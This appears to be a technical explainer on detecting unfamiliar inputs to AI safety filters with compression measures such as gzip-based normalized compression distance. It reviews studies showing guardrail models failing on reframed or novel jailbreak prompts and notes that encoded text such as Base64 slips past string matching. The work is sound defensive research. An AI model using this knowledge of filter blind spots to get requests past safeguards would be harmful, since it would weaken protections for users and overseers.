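# Compression-based detection of out-of-distribution inputs to AI safety filters

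## Safety filters, unfamiliar inputs and compressed length

A safety filter is a model or rule that refuses, blocks or passes requests to an AI system. Some filters are separate programs that check each request before it reaches the system. Others are part of the system itself, which developers train to refuse certain requests. Most filters learn from examples and are least reliable on requests unlike those examples. Researchers call such requests out-of-distribution (OOD), and call requests that resemble the examples in-distribution.

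Compression-based detection is a proposed way to spot requests that are unfamiliar to a safety filter, using little computation. A compressor such as gzip, a common file-shrinking program, shortens text by exploiting patterns in it. Text that resembles something the compressor has just processed should shrink more than text that doesn't, so the compressed size might indicate that a request is unfamiliar to the filter. Most of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as recognising malware and spam, and may not carry over to safety filters.

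### How a filter learns its verdicts

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba built a family of open filters. The team wrote a policy of nine categories, including violence, self-harm, copyright violation and jailbreaks (requests crafted to get around a model's safety training), then assembled more than 1.19 million labelled samples. Language models wrote many of the prompts from seed examples and keywords. Some prompts came in pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the filter would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. Several Qwen models voted on the labels, which the team checked against a small set labelled by people. Finally, the team trained a language model to reproduce the labels.

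The finished filter labels every prompt "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and has no label for prompts unlike anything in its training data. "Controversial" prompts are those on which reasonable policies differ. The team found them by training a strict and a lenient version of the filter on different mixes of examples and collecting the prompts on which the two disagreed. With twice as many safe examples, the filter began to pass borderline prompts that it had previously marked unsafe. So even for prompts close to the training data, the verdict depends on which examples the developers included.

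Training constrains a safety filter's verdict less on inputs further from its training data, and the filter's own confidence is a poor warning of this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with image classifiers. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other, because its training did not reward it for learning what distinguishes both animals from aeroplanes. Similarly, a safety filter has learned the features that separate harmful from harmless prompts within its training set, which may not be the features that separate the training set from everything else.

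Models that refuse harmful requests themselves also depend on how well their training data covers each type of harm. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained three open models to prefer safe responses over unsafe ones, then sorted the test prompts by type of harm. With the standard training method, the models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of prompts from categories that were rare in training (each under 5% of training prompts), compared with 16.5% of prompts from better-covered categories.

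### Young's test of ten guardrail models

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available guardrail models (separate safety filters, from developers including Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA and Alibaba) on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless conversations. The other 145 were new, and most of them presented a suspect aim as professional work, such as a security test or academic research. Each filter judged each prompt once, and parsing rules converted its output to "refuse" or "allow".

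Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but 33.8% of the new ones, a fall of 57.2 percentage points. Young reports separate accuracies on public and new prompts for nine of the ten models. The last column below shows each model's accuracy on all prompts labelled "refuse", both public and new.

| Model | Public prompts (%) | New prompts (%) | All "refuse" prompts (%) |
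|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 82.0 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 78.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 77.1 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 44.9 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 44.8 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 57.6 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 32.2 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21.8 |

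The new set is small, and Young puts its margin of error at 8.2 points either way, but Qwen3Guard-8B's fall is much larger than that.

The mix of prompts is a bigger problem. The public set contains about 500 harmless prompts, which most of the filters pass without trouble, whereas 135 of the 145 new prompts carry the label "refuse". A filter that passes nearly everything will look worse on the new set whether or not the prompts are unfamiliar. LlamaGuard-3-8B is a case in point. Its accuracy drops from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it caught only 21.8% of the "refuse" prompts overall, so the drop comes from the mix. Much the same goes for ShieldGemma-9B, and for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young singles out as the best generaliser. Qwen3Guard-8B is different. Young's totals imply that it caught roughly 90% of the public "refuse" prompts, so its collapse on the new ones is real. (The counts listed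 for the separate sources add up to 1,545, a hundred more than the stated total, but the accuracy figures are consistent with 1,445.)

Some of the labels are also debatable. One published example, labelled as an attack with a research framing, is a question about how an organisation would detect and mitigate a disinformation campaign. Another is a plea for a late refund after a grandmother's death. Many people would let both through. Young reports near-perfect agreement between annotators, but annotators can agree on a standard that the filters' developers never adopted.

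Contamination could also explain the gap. If the public prompts, or close copies of them, were in a filter's training data, the filter may have memorised the answers. In that case the 91.0% is too high, but the 33.8% stands. Young raises this possibility but says it cannot be proved from the data, since overfitting to a style of prompt would produce the same gap. *GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case. The detector protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score (a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct) on a benchmark that overlaps public data. It scored zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests and harmless counterparts. *GuardNet* attributes the difference to memorisation. Another possible explanation is that protectai-v2 was built to find prompt injections, which are instructions smuggled into text that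 an AI system processes, while JailbreakBench consists largely of direct requests.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested the effect of unfamiliar inputs more cleanly. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 malicious and benign prompts, and each time held out one whole dataset for testing. On a dataset called mosscap, accuracy was 99.5% when the training data included other mosscap prompts and 79.4% when it included none. Across the six datasets that allow this comparison, accuracy dropped by 1.2 to 25.4 points. These drops are much smaller than Qwen3Guard-8B's 57.2 points, and they concern Fomin's own classifiers rather than filters in use, but memorised test prompts are a less likely explanation for them.

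Fomin also found that a classifier could identify the dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. A filter can therefore score well by learning to recognize datasets instead of harm. This is a problem for filters, but it is mildly encouraging for detecting unfamiliar prompts, since prompts from different datasets evidently differ strongly.

### Unfamiliar, harmful, misjudged

Many of Young's new prompts were unlike the public ones, were labeled "refuse" and got the wrong verdict, but a prompt can have any one of these properties without the others.

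Base64 is an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits with no readable words. A request for a cake recipe written in Base64 looks unlike almost everything in a typical filter's training data, but it is harmless, so passing it is the correct decision. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should still flag the request, although the flag would not benefit the person who wanted the recipe.

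A prompt's unfamiliarity depends only on the training data, while its harmfulness depends on the policy. Whether a filter misjudges the prompt depends on both the policy and the particular filter, so a different filter trained on the same data could get it right. Prompts can also be rare without causing errors. In Kumar and colleagues' results, prompts about child sexual abuse made up under 1% of the training data, yet the trained models gave no harmful responses to them.

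In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should catch a model's errors, and they tested how well detecting unfamiliar inputs does this. They used image classifiers and 27 sets of unfamiliar images: pictures of new kinds of object, familiar pictures with altered brightness or blur, and pictures altered on purpose to fool the network. They simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. Even with new kinds of object, it typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because classifiers also make mistakes on familiar images. With altered images it missed more, and it also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly. One network, for instance, was still right 80% of the time after a moderate change in brightness, down from 94%.

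The distinction has since appeared in aircraft engineering. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) propose separate monitors for a system that detects runways during landing: one for conditions outside the intended use, one for images unlike the training data, and one for signs that the model itself is failing.

In a safety filter, an OOD flag is a reason to check a prompt again, perhaps with a slower and better filter, but it is weak grounds for blocking the prompt. The flag can still be useful because new attacks often look strange. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), for example, treats new jailbreaks as OOD inputs and uses the flagged ones to update its filter.

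### Scoring a detector

A detector of unfamiliar prompts gives each prompt a score, and an operator flags everything above some threshold. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary prompts that the operator flags by mistake. The other common measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that plots the share of OOD prompts caught against the false positive rate as the threshold moves.)

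Suppose four ordinary prompts score 2, 3, 4 and 7, and two OOD prompts score 5 and 9. The OOD prompt at 9 scores higher than all four ordinary prompts, and the one at 5 scores higher than three of them. The OOD prompt therefore scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 7/8, or 0.875. A threshold of 4.5 catches both OOD prompts but also flags the ordinary prompt that scored 7, for a false positive rate of 1 in 4. Raising the threshold to 8 reduces that rate to zero but misses the OOD prompt that scored 5.

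The same measure works for any task with two classes, including the filter's own task of ranking malicious prompts above benign ones. On that task, Fomin's classifier on the model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.996 in ordinary testing and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out of training. On the three other models, the held-out score ranged from 0.829 to 0.920.

Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to guess whether a prompt came from their training data or from a safety benchmark, using embeddings (vectors of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts, with similar meanings close together). It reached an AUROC of 0.964 to 0.998 on three benchmarks, but only 0.503 when separating two halves of the training data, so the sources clearly differ. However, this classifier learned from examples of both sources, while a deployed detector has only the training data. Detection can fail badly under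 that constraint. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used distances between its internal features to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network had never been trained to tell dogs from cats.

### What compressed length measures

A compressor does not depend on features that a classifier learned for another task. Compressors such as gzip are lossless, meaning that the original can be rebuilt exactly from the output. The compressed length of a text x, written C(x), is the size of the compressor's output for x. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) explains that most popular compressors replace each repeated stretch of text with a short pointer to the earlier copy.

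The theoretical ideal behind compressed length is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x and stops. A million repetitions of "ab" have very low complexity because a one-line program can print them. For a typical string of random letters, no program much shorter than the string can print it.

No program can compute K(x) for every string x. If one could, a short program could use it to check all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. But that string would then be the output of a short program, so its complexity would be small, which is a contradiction.

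What one can do is approach K(x) from above. A compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that outputs x, and so

K(x) ≤ C(x) + c,

with both lengths in the same unit and c standing for the length of the decompressor, which is the same for every x. Two cautions apply. For a prompt of a couple of hundred characters, c is far larger than the prompt, so the bound means little as an absolute figure, and only comparisons between compressed lengths are of any use. The bound can also be very loose. A short program prints the first million digits of pi, yet gzip finds no pattern in them and saves only what comes from having ten symbols instead of a full character set. Ordinary text leaves a gap too. Hurwitz and colleagues report that gzip reduces one gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, while the best known compressor gets it down to about 97.

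That compressor relies on neural networks that predict what comes next, and the link between prediction and compression is exact. An event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode under the best possible code. A coin flip takes 1 bit, an event with a chance of 1 in 8 takes 3, and one with a chance of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. The lengths for successive symbols add up, so the length for a whole text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. Arithmetic coding turns any model that predicts the next symbol into a compressor that comes very close to these lengths, so a language model can be used in place of gzip. The compressed length then measures how surprising the text is to the model.

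This gives a reason to expect unfamiliar text to cost more. Let q be the distribution that a compressor has fitted and p the one that the text really comes from. The average cost per symbol is

H(p) + KL(p‖q),

where H(p), the entropy, is the cost under a code made for p, and KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the penalty for using a code made for q. Take a compressor that expects the letter a 90% of the time and b 10% of the time. On text that matches, it spends about 0.47 bits per letter. On text with equal numbers of a and b it spends about 1.74 bits, of which 1 is entropy and 0.74 is penalty.

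The penalty measures how unfamiliar a text is, but a compressor gives only the total compressed length. A text made up only of the letter "a" is also unfamiliar to this compressor, yet it compresses to 0.15 bits per letter, fewer than familiar text. Similarly, a long, intricate but ordinary prompt can take more bits than a short, strange one.

Compressed length alone measures how complicated a prompt is. To measure how unfamiliar the prompt is to the filter, the compressor also needs examples of the filter's training data. A common way to use these examples is the normalized compression distance, which scores how different two texts are by comparing their size when compressed together with their sizes when compressed separately. Safety prompts are hard to score this way because they are short and because a harmful request and a harmless one may differ by a single word. The question is whether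 compressed lengths alone are enough to identify prompts that are unlike the filter's training data.

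## How the normalized compression distance works

The normalized compression distance (NCD) uses only the sizes of compressed files, so it needs no training or list of features. The similarities it detects depend on the patterns the compressor can exploit, which for gzip are mostly repeated strings of characters.

### Copying from earlier text

gzip uses LZ77, a method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1977. The compressor reads a text from left to right. At each position it searches the text it has already read for the longest stretch that matches what comes next. If it finds a match of at least three characters, it writes a pointer, which records how far back to go and how many characters to copy. Otherwise it writes the next character as it stands and moves on by one. A second stage, Huffman coding, gives common characters and pointers shorter bit codes than rare ones.

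The prompts "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", which the Qwen team paired in its training data, show what happens when a compressor gets two texts joined end to end:

1. "How to make a bomb" repeats no stretch of three characters, so the compressor writes out all 18 of its characters.
2. The second prompt opens with 14 characters ("How to make a" and a space) that also stand 18 places earlier. The compressor writes one pointer: go back 18, copy 14.
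3. It finds no match for the next stretch, so it writes the letter "c".
4. The last three letters, "ake", stand seven places earlier in "make". The compressor writes a second pointer: go back 7, copy 3.

The second prompt therefore takes two pointers and one letter. (gzip also writes out the second "H", because it never points back to the first character of a file.) In gzip's output, the bomb prompt takes 38 bytes, the cake prompt 36, and the two together 43, so the cake prompt adds only 5 bytes after the bomb prompt.

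"Best sponge recipe" is much closer in meaning to "How to make a cake" than the bomb prompt is, but it shares no sequence of three characters with the cake prompt. gzip compresses the pair to 54 bytes, 18 more than the cake prompt alone. This measure places the cake prompt closer to the bomb prompt than to the sponge prompt.

### From an ideal distance to a computable one

NCD is a practical stand-in for an ideal distance that no program can compute. The ideal distance is based on K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. If y contains most of the information in x, the program can be short. *Normalized Information Distance* (Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a photograph and its negative, which differ at every pixel, though a very short program, "invert every pixel", turns one into the other.

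K(x|y) depends on the direction. It takes almost no program to turn the *Mona Lisa* into a blank canvas, but the reverse takes a full description of the painting. The information distance uses the harder direction:

E(x,y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)}.

Up to a small logarithmic term, this is also the length of the shortest single program that turns each string into the other. For example, given two unrelated random bit strings of the same length, a program that stores the positions where they differ can convert either one into the other.

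The information distance is an absolute number of bits, which makes it a poor measure of similarity. Two strings of a million bits that lie 1,000 bits apart are nearly the same, while two strings of 1,000 bits at that distance have nothing in common. Vitányi and colleagues illustrate the problem with the bacterium *E. coli*, whose genome has about 4.8 million bases, and its relative *H. influenzae*, with about 1.8 million. The difference in length dominates the distance between them, so *H. influenzae* comes out closer to a more remote species whose genome happens to be of similar size. Dividing by the larger of the two complexities corrects for this and gives the normalized information distance:

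NID(x,y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}.

The distance runs from 0 for identical strings to 1 for strings with nothing in common. Dividing by length instead would break the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Dividing by K(x,y), the complexity of the pair, would give two completely unrelated strings a distance of only 1/2.

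The next step is to get rid of the conditional terms, since an ordinary compressor has no direct equivalent of K(x|y). A program can produce both strings by first producing y and then producing x from y. Up to a logarithmic term, no program does better, so

K(x|y) ≈ K(xy) − K(y),

where xy is x followed by y. In the same way, K(y|x) ≈ K(xy) − K(x). The larger of these two is the one that subtracts the smaller complexity, so the top of the fraction becomes K(xy) − min{K(x), K(y)}. Replacing each K with a compressed length C gives

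NCD(x,y) = (C(xy) − m) / M,

where m is the smaller and M the larger of the two separate compressed lengths, C(x) and C(y).

When y is the text with the larger compressed length, the normalized compression distance is [C(xy) − C(x)] / C(y). This is the compressed length that y adds when it follows x, as a fraction of its length when compressed alone.

The ideal distance, the normalized information distance, is a metric up to negligible errors, so it obeys the triangle inequality and the other usual rules for distances. It is also universal. *The Similarity Metric* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2004) proved that if two strings are close under any normalized distance from a very wide class, including all the computable ones, they are at least as close under the normalized information distance, with an error that shrinks as the strings become more complex. In principle this covers similarity of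 meaning, as long as some program can measure it.

NCD does not automatically have either guarantee. *Clustering by Compression* (Cilibrasi and Vitanyi, 2005) lists three gaps between the theory and its own practice. The universality holds in full only for indefinitely long strings. For strings of a fixed length, it covers only distances that a very short program can compute, and a program that encodes the fact that a sponge is a kind of cake would be far longer than an 18-character prompt.

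The second gap is that nobody can compute how far NCD lies from the ideal, the normalized information distance. Compressors approach K(x) steadily from above, but *Compression-based Similarity* (2011) reports that no program can even approach the normalized information distance steadily from above or from below. It also reports that any function a program can approach in this way differs from the ideal by an amount that no program can compute.

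Third, a better compressor need not give a better distance. NCD subtracts one compressed length from another and divides the result by a third, so the distance can become less accurate even when all three lengths get shorter. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi did not notice this in their experiments, but Hurwitz and colleagues cite later work with language models as compressors in which better compression did not go with better classification.

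Cilibrasi and Vitanyi did prove that NCD is a metric if the compressor is "normal", meaning that it meets four conditions up to a logarithmic error:

- A second copy of a text adds nothing: C(xx) = C(x).
- Adding text never makes the output smaller: C(xy) ≥ C(x).
- The order of the texts makes no difference: C(xy) = C(yx).
- C(xy) + C(z) ≤ C(xz) + C(yz), a condition that leads to the triangle inequality.

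Even then, the rules hold only up to an error of order (log n)/n, where n is the length of the longest string involved. This error is negligible for a novel but may matter for something as short as a prompt.

### One saving, several ways to scale it

Researchers have proposed several relatives of NCD, and most of them start from the same quantity, the number of bytes saved by compressing two texts together:

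s = C(x) + C(y) − C(xy).

Hurwitz and colleagues write NCD, the compression-based dissimilarity measure (CDM) and the compression-based cosine (CosS) as 1 − s/f, where only the normalizing term f differs between the measures. For NCD, f is the larger of the two compressed lengths, which gives the formula above.

They also work through a small example with the strings x = ababa, y = babab and z = abcefg. Their illustrative compressed lengths are 4 bytes for x, 4 for y and 5 for z. Compressed together, x and y take 5 bytes because they share a pattern, while x and z take 8. So

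NCD(x,y) = (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25 and NCD(x,z) = (8 − 4)/5 = 0.80.

(Real gzip output for strings this short would be more than 20 bytes each.) The same lengths give these values for the variants:

| Measure | Normalizing term f | x and y | x and z |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCD | max{C(x), C(y)} | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| CDM | C(x) + C(y) | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| CosS | √(C(x)·C(y)) | 0.25 | 0.78 |

By all three measures, y is closer to x than z is. CDM looks different mainly because its scale starts at 1/2 for identical texts instead of 0. Hurwitz and colleagues think experiments give such similar results with different measures because the measures share the same form.

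The normalizing term matters more when the two texts differ greatly in size. If a prompt that compresses to 40 bytes appears word for word in a document that compresses to 4,000, compressing them together saves at most about 40 bytes, so NCD is about 1 − 40/4,000 = 0.99. CosS is 0.90, which is not much better. A short prompt therefore can't get a low NCD against a long document, so NCD suits texts of roughly equal size.

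### The clustering experiments

NCD became known for sorting files into sensible groups without prior knowledge of their contents. Li, Chen and colleagues began with the mitochondrial DNA of 20 mammals, about 18,000 bases per species. Biologists disagreed about which two of primates, rodents and ferungulates (which include cats, seals, horses, cows and whales) are most closely related, and the mitochondrial proteins were split evenly between two answers. The team estimated the distance between every pair of genomes with GenCompress, a compressor made for DNA, and used standard software to build a tree from the distances. The tree put primates with ferungulates, the answer most biologists accepted at the time. Trees built from the frequencies of short blocks of DNA made no sense. A tree built from a one-directional distance, with K(x|y) estimated by the same compressor, misplaced one of the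 marsupials.

Biologists have since concluded, largely from DNA in the cell nucleus, that primates are closer to rodents, so the agreement that impressed people in 2004 is weaker evidence than it seemed. The method may well have measured the similarity of the mitochondrial sequences correctly, but that similarity was an imperfect guide to ancestry.

Li, Chen and colleagues used gzip to compare translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 52 languages and built a language tree from the results. The tree recovered the main families, including Romance, Celtic, Germanic and Slavic, but it put English and Maltese among the Romance languages. English is Germanic and Maltese descends from Arabic, but both have borrowed many words from Latin or its descendants, and the Declaration is full of them.

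Cilibrasi and Vitanyi tried the method on a much wider range of files:

- **Mixed files.** Gene sequences, excerpts from a novel, music files, Linux programs and compiled Java files all ended up with their own kind.
- **Music.** Of 36 pieces, 12 each from jazz, rock and pop, and classical music, ten of each genre landed in the right part of the tree.
- **Handwriting.** Of 30 images of the digits 4, 5 and 6, 28 landed in the right group. Accuracy fell when the researchers included all ten digits. When they fed the distances to a trained classifier instead, it recognised 85% of single digits, while the best specialised systems scored in the upper nineties.
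- **Literature.** Works by five Russian authors fell into perfect groups by author in the original Russian. In English translation there were errors, and the groups partly followed the translators.

The translated novels are the most instructive case for safety filters. Translation kept their plots and ideas but changed the strings of characters, and this changed the distances.

These are good results for a method that uses no knowledge of genes or music, but most of the files were long and the collections small. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi found that the trees worked best with up to about 25 items and got worse at 40 or more. In a larger experiment with 24 species, most of the distances also lay close together, between 0.9 and 1. The chimpanzee was 0.667 from the human, 0.926 from the cow and 0.954 from the carp, so a fellow mammal was only 0.028 closer than a fish. A tree-building program can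 use such small differences because it compares many distances with one another, but a detector of unfamiliar prompts needs a threshold, so it would have much less room for error.

The experiments also depended on a sensible choice of file format. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi warn that comparing texts by the same author in two different character encodings is "bound to fail". The ideal distance would barely change, since a short program converts one encoding into the other, but gzip finds few shared strings. NCD would likewise put a Base64 prompt far from its plain-text original, which helps to detect unusual inputs but not to recognise the underlying request.

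### Broken rules and fixed overhead

Real compressors do not meet the conditions for a metric exactly. Meyers, MacSween and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny, Hardware-Independent, Compression-based Classification*, found counterexamples to all four rules of a metric for each of three compressors: gzip, bz2 and brotli. These are the ones for gzip:

| Rule | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| A text is at distance 0 from itself | NCD(A, A) = 0.05 |
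| No distance is negative | NCD(AAAA, AAAA) = −0.04 |
| Order makes no difference | NCD(AA, BAA) = 0.13, but NCD(BAA, AA) = 0.04 |
| A detour is never shorter | The distance from AAA to A is greater than the distance from AAA to AAAA plus that from AAAA to A |

The first value comes from the fixed parts of a gzip file. Every file starts with a header of at least 10 bytes and ends with an 8-byte trailer, which holds a checksum and the length of the original. The compressed content of "A" takes 3 bytes and that of "AA" takes 4, so the files are 21 and 22 bytes long, and

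NCD(A, A) = (22 − 21)/21 = 1/21 ≈ 0.05.

The value is negative because the joint file is smaller than the file for one half of it. gzip writes out "AAAA" in full, which takes 24 bytes, but it shortens eight As to two letters and a pointer, which takes 23.

All these strings have ten characters or fewer, and at that length the error terms in Cilibrasi and Vitanyi's theorem allow almost any result. The counterexamples therefore don't refute the theorem, and Meyers and colleagues found that NCD classified well despite them. As simple repairs, they suggest setting the distance between identical texts to 0, and either sorting the two texts alphabetically before joining them or averaging the results for both orders.

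Those repairs leave the overhead in place, and for short prompts it is the more serious defect. The 18 fixed bytes cancel out of the top of the NCD fraction, where one compressed length is subtracted from another, but they remain in the bottom. This pulls every score towards zero, and the shorter the prompt, the stronger the pull. For the 18-character prompts above, the effect is large:

| Pair | NCD from whole gzip files | NCD without the 18 fixed bytes |
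|---|---|---|
| Bomb prompt and cake prompt | 7/38 = 0.18 | 7/20 = 0.35 |
| Cake prompt and sponge prompt | 18/38 = 0.47 | 18/20 = 0.90 |

The cake and sponge prompts share no string that gzip can use, yet the distance between them is only 0.47 when calculated from the sizes of whole gzip files. Two long documents with as little in common would score close to 1. An operator who used long prompts to choose a threshold of, say, 0.8 would never flag a prompt as short as these, however unusual it was.

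The 18 bytes can easily be subtracted, or avoided by using the raw compressed stream, which has no header or trailer, but neither step makes the score much finer. gzip output comes in whole bytes, so for a prompt that takes 20 bytes when compressed, one byte more or less moves the score by 0.05. Each pointer also takes up to about two bytes in these examples, so replacing a three-letter match with a pointer saves little more than one byte. A single shared phrase, such as "How to make a", can then affect the score more than everything else in the prompt.

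### The 32 KB window

The distance also becomes unreliable for long texts, because a gzip pointer can reach back at most 32 KB (32,768 bytes), a range called the window. When gzip compresses two copies of a longer file back to back, each part of the second copy is out of range of its match in the first, so gzip compresses the second copy almost from scratch. The distance between the file and itself then approaches 1 instead of 0.

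Cebrián Ramos, Alfonseca and Ortega de la Puente (2005), in *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance*, measured how file size skews the distance for several compressors. Cebrián Ramos's doctoral thesis (2007), *Using Algorithmic Information Theory and Stochastic Modeling to Improve Classification*, gives a fuller account. The tests compared increasingly long opening portions of files with themselves, using the Calgary Corpus, a standard benchmark for compressors. For bzip2, which works on blocks of up to 900 KB, the self-distance was between 0.2 and 0.3 when both copies fitted into one block, and rose as high as 0.9 when they did not. Cebrián Ramos recommends keeping the combined length of the two texts comfortably within the compressor's window or block.

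*On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware* (Borbely, 2015) extended the test to files of up to 51 MB. Four compressors, including zlib (which uses the same method as gzip), all failed the condition that a second copy of a file should add almost nothing to the compressed size. Borbely then used NCD to assign Android malware to one of four families by comparing each file with one randomly chosen example of each family. With bz2, accuracy rose from 29.8% to 75.4% when the examples were all smaller than 200 KB. With zlib, it stayed at around 30%, which is unsurprising, since 200 KB is still six times zlib's window. Cutting the files into chunks and placing the most similar chunks side by side raised zlib's accuracy from 33.3% to 43.3%.

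Two prompts of ordinary length easily fit in gzip's window. The limit matters when someone joins many reference prompts into one text and compresses a new prompt after it. The window holds about 160 prompts of 200 characters, while Qwen3Guard's training data contains more than 1.19 million samples. If those samples were the reference text, gzip would compare the new prompt with only about the last 160, and the order of the file would determine which samples those were.

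## Scoring a prompt against a reference set

A distance compares two texts, but a detector must give each new prompt a single score based on many stored prompts. These form the reference set, which represents the filter's training data. A detector can compare the new prompt with each stored prompt separately, join all the stored prompts and compress the new one after them, compress it with a dictionary built from them, or compare the phrases a compressor finds in each text. In all four designs, a higher score means a less familiar prompt.

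### Distance to the nearest prompts

The detector takes a new prompt x, the stored prompts and a whole number k. It computes the NCD between x and every stored prompt and outputs the kth smallest as the score. If the three smallest distances were 0.62, 0.71 and 0.74, the score would be 0.62 with k = 1 and 0.74 with k = 3.

With k = 1, a single bad example in the reference set, such as a widely shared jailbreak, would make every later copy of it look familiar. A larger k requires several close neighbours before a prompt looks familiar, but then an ordinary prompt of a rare type looks unfamiliar if the set contains only one or two similar prompts.

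*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) tested this rule on image classifiers, using distances between embeddings instead of NCD. The paper set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, which requires no examples of unfamiliar ones. Averaging the distances to the k nearest images worked about as well as using only the kth distance.

To apply the rule with NCD, the detector has to compress x together with every reference prompt. It can store the compressed length of each reference prompt rather than recompute it, as Meyers and colleagues recommend.

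### Conditional code length

Joining the reference prompts into one long text, B, replaces all those comparisons with one. The score is the number of bytes that x adds when it follows B, which is a computable stand-in for K(x|B):

```
Once:
    B = all reference prompts, joined with separators
    base = C(B)

For each new prompt x:
    added = C(B followed by x) - base
    score = 8 * added / number of characters in x
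    flag x if score > threshold
```

The factor of 8 converts bytes to bits, so the score is in bits per character.

*Anomaly Sequences Detection from Logs Based on Compression* (Wang, Han and Fang, 2011) uses the same idea to find unusual sequences in program logs. In its gzip example, four normal sequences, joined as 1234123512341235, compress to 30 bytes. Adding another 1234 leaves the size at 30, adding 1237 instead raises it to 31, and adding 32145 raises it to 35, so the three candidates score 0, 1 and 5. Subtracting the original compressed size from the new one cancels out gzip's header and trailer, which distort NCD for short texts.

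Wang and colleagues rejected gzip for real logs. Its window drops older reference data, and it also matches patterns that span two adjacent sequences, such as 34123 in the example, which no normal sequence contains. The separators in the pseudocode make such matches less likely.

They switched to a compressor that builds a grammar, a set of rules in which one symbol stands for a repeated string. After the sequences 1234, 1235, 1234 and 1237, the grammar has a symbol for 123. The new sequence 1239 adds two symbols to the grammar, while 2238 adds four and so counts as stranger. The grammar isn't limited to a window of recent sequences, so early ones still affect the score.

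### Compressed length under a trained dictionary

A simple implementation of conditional code length compresses all of B again for every prompt. The compressor zstandard can do most of this work in advance. According to Meta's documentation for zstandard, a training program reads sample texts and builds a dictionary of strings that many of them share, plus tables that give common symbols short codes. When zstandard later compresses a prompt, it can refer to strings in the dictionary as if they were earlier text.

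```
Once:
    D = train_dict(reference prompts, maximum size)
    empty = size of compress("", D)

For each new prompt x:
    added = size of compress(x, D) - empty
    score = 8 * added / number of characters in x
    flag x if score > threshold
```

Subtracting the compressed size of an empty text removes zstandard's fixed bytes, which would otherwise inflate the scores of short prompts. Python's standard library includes both functions, as *compression.zstd* documents.

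Compression dictionaries help most with small inputs such as prompts. Meta considers about 100 KB a reasonable dictionary size and recommends training on about 100 times as much text, but adds that a few thousand samples should suffice. These two recommendations conflict for short prompts. A 100 KB dictionary would need 10 MB of text, or 50,000 prompts of 200 characters. An operator with only 3,000 such prompts has 600 KB, enough for a 6 KB dictionary under the 100-times rule.

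A dictionary is also built mostly from common strings. If a type of request makes up 0.1% of the filter's training data, the dictionary may include no strings from it, and the detector may then flag such requests even though the filter was trained on similar ones.

Meta advises users to retrain a dictionary when it becomes less effective, since data change over time. This helps save storage, but in a detector, worse compression is the sign that prompts have moved away from the filter's training data, and retraining the dictionary would remove that sign. The operator should therefore replace the dictionary only when the developers retrain the filter.

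### Lempel-Ziv Jaccard distance

Raff and Nicholas (2017), in *Lempel-Ziv Jaccard Distance, an Effective Alternative to Ssdeep and Sdhash*, describe a distance (LZJD) that doesn't use compressed lengths at all. It uses only the phrases that a simplified Lempel-Ziv compressor would collect:

1. Start at the beginning of the text with an empty set of phrases.
2. Take the shortest string from the current position that is not yet in the set, add it, and move to the character after it.
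3. Repeat until the text ends.
4. Do the same for the other text, then compare the two sets, A and B:

LZJD = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The fraction, called the Jaccard similarity, is the number of phrases the texts share divided by the number of different phrases in both.

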